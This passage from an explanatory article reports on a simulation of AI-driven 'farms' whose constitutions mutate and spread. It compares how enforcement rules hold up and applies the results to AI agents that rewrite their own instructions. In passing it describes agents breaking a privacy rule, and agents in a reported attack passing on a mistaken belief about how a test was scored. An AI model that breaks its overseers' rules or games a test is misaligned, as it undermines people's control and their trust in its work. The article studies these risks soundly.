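The pragmatic constitution addresses the tipping point. In the mathematical version, its farms give beer and exclude others only when they form a large majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farms. They are never at a disadvantage, and when mutations are very rare, every farm is pragmatic at least half the time. In the less extreme language-model version, a farm gives 30% instead of 50% when its partner doesn't commit to giving, and relaxes its trading rules when the average share given falls below 40%. Humans received about 25% more beer than from either kind of strict enforcer, but giving still declined over time. Some of the pragmatic farms' success may be due to information about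 average giving that the other farms didn't receive.

### From farms to real organisations

The main pattern appeared with more than one language model. Over ten runs each with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the four constitutions ranked in the same order. The pragmatic constitution also ranked first in single runs with GPT-5-mini, though in one of two variants the norm enforcers gave a smaller share than the altruistic enforcers. Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to save money, so 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular number of weeks in a company.

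The simulation also makes enforcement easier by showing each farm an accurate summary of its partner's principles. A real agent's instructions may be secret or a poor guide to what it does, so Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead. Enforcement also needs many producers that depend on one another, and Chassang says it can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated.

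The largest difference is in how agents multiply. Farms with more resources make more copies of themselves, but official reports on the Hugging Face attack don't suggest that the agents there did so. Their ideas spread instead, as when one agent passed on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored and a later agent accepted it. Chassang takes this as evidence that similar dynamics already exist, but the simulation doesn't model ideas that spread between agents separately from the rest of their instructions.

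The simulation is therefore most relevant to a future where AI agents control resources and people no longer decide which agents get copied. But it also shows that rules that would repel a single rule-breaker can fail when agents rewrite themselves often. The billing company still controls the copying, so it has simpler options than the farms did. It can put the privacy rule where no coder can edit it and delete any coder that breaks it. It also has good reason not to copy the pragmatic constitution, because a privacy rule modelled on it would relax when most coders break it, which is when patients most need protection.
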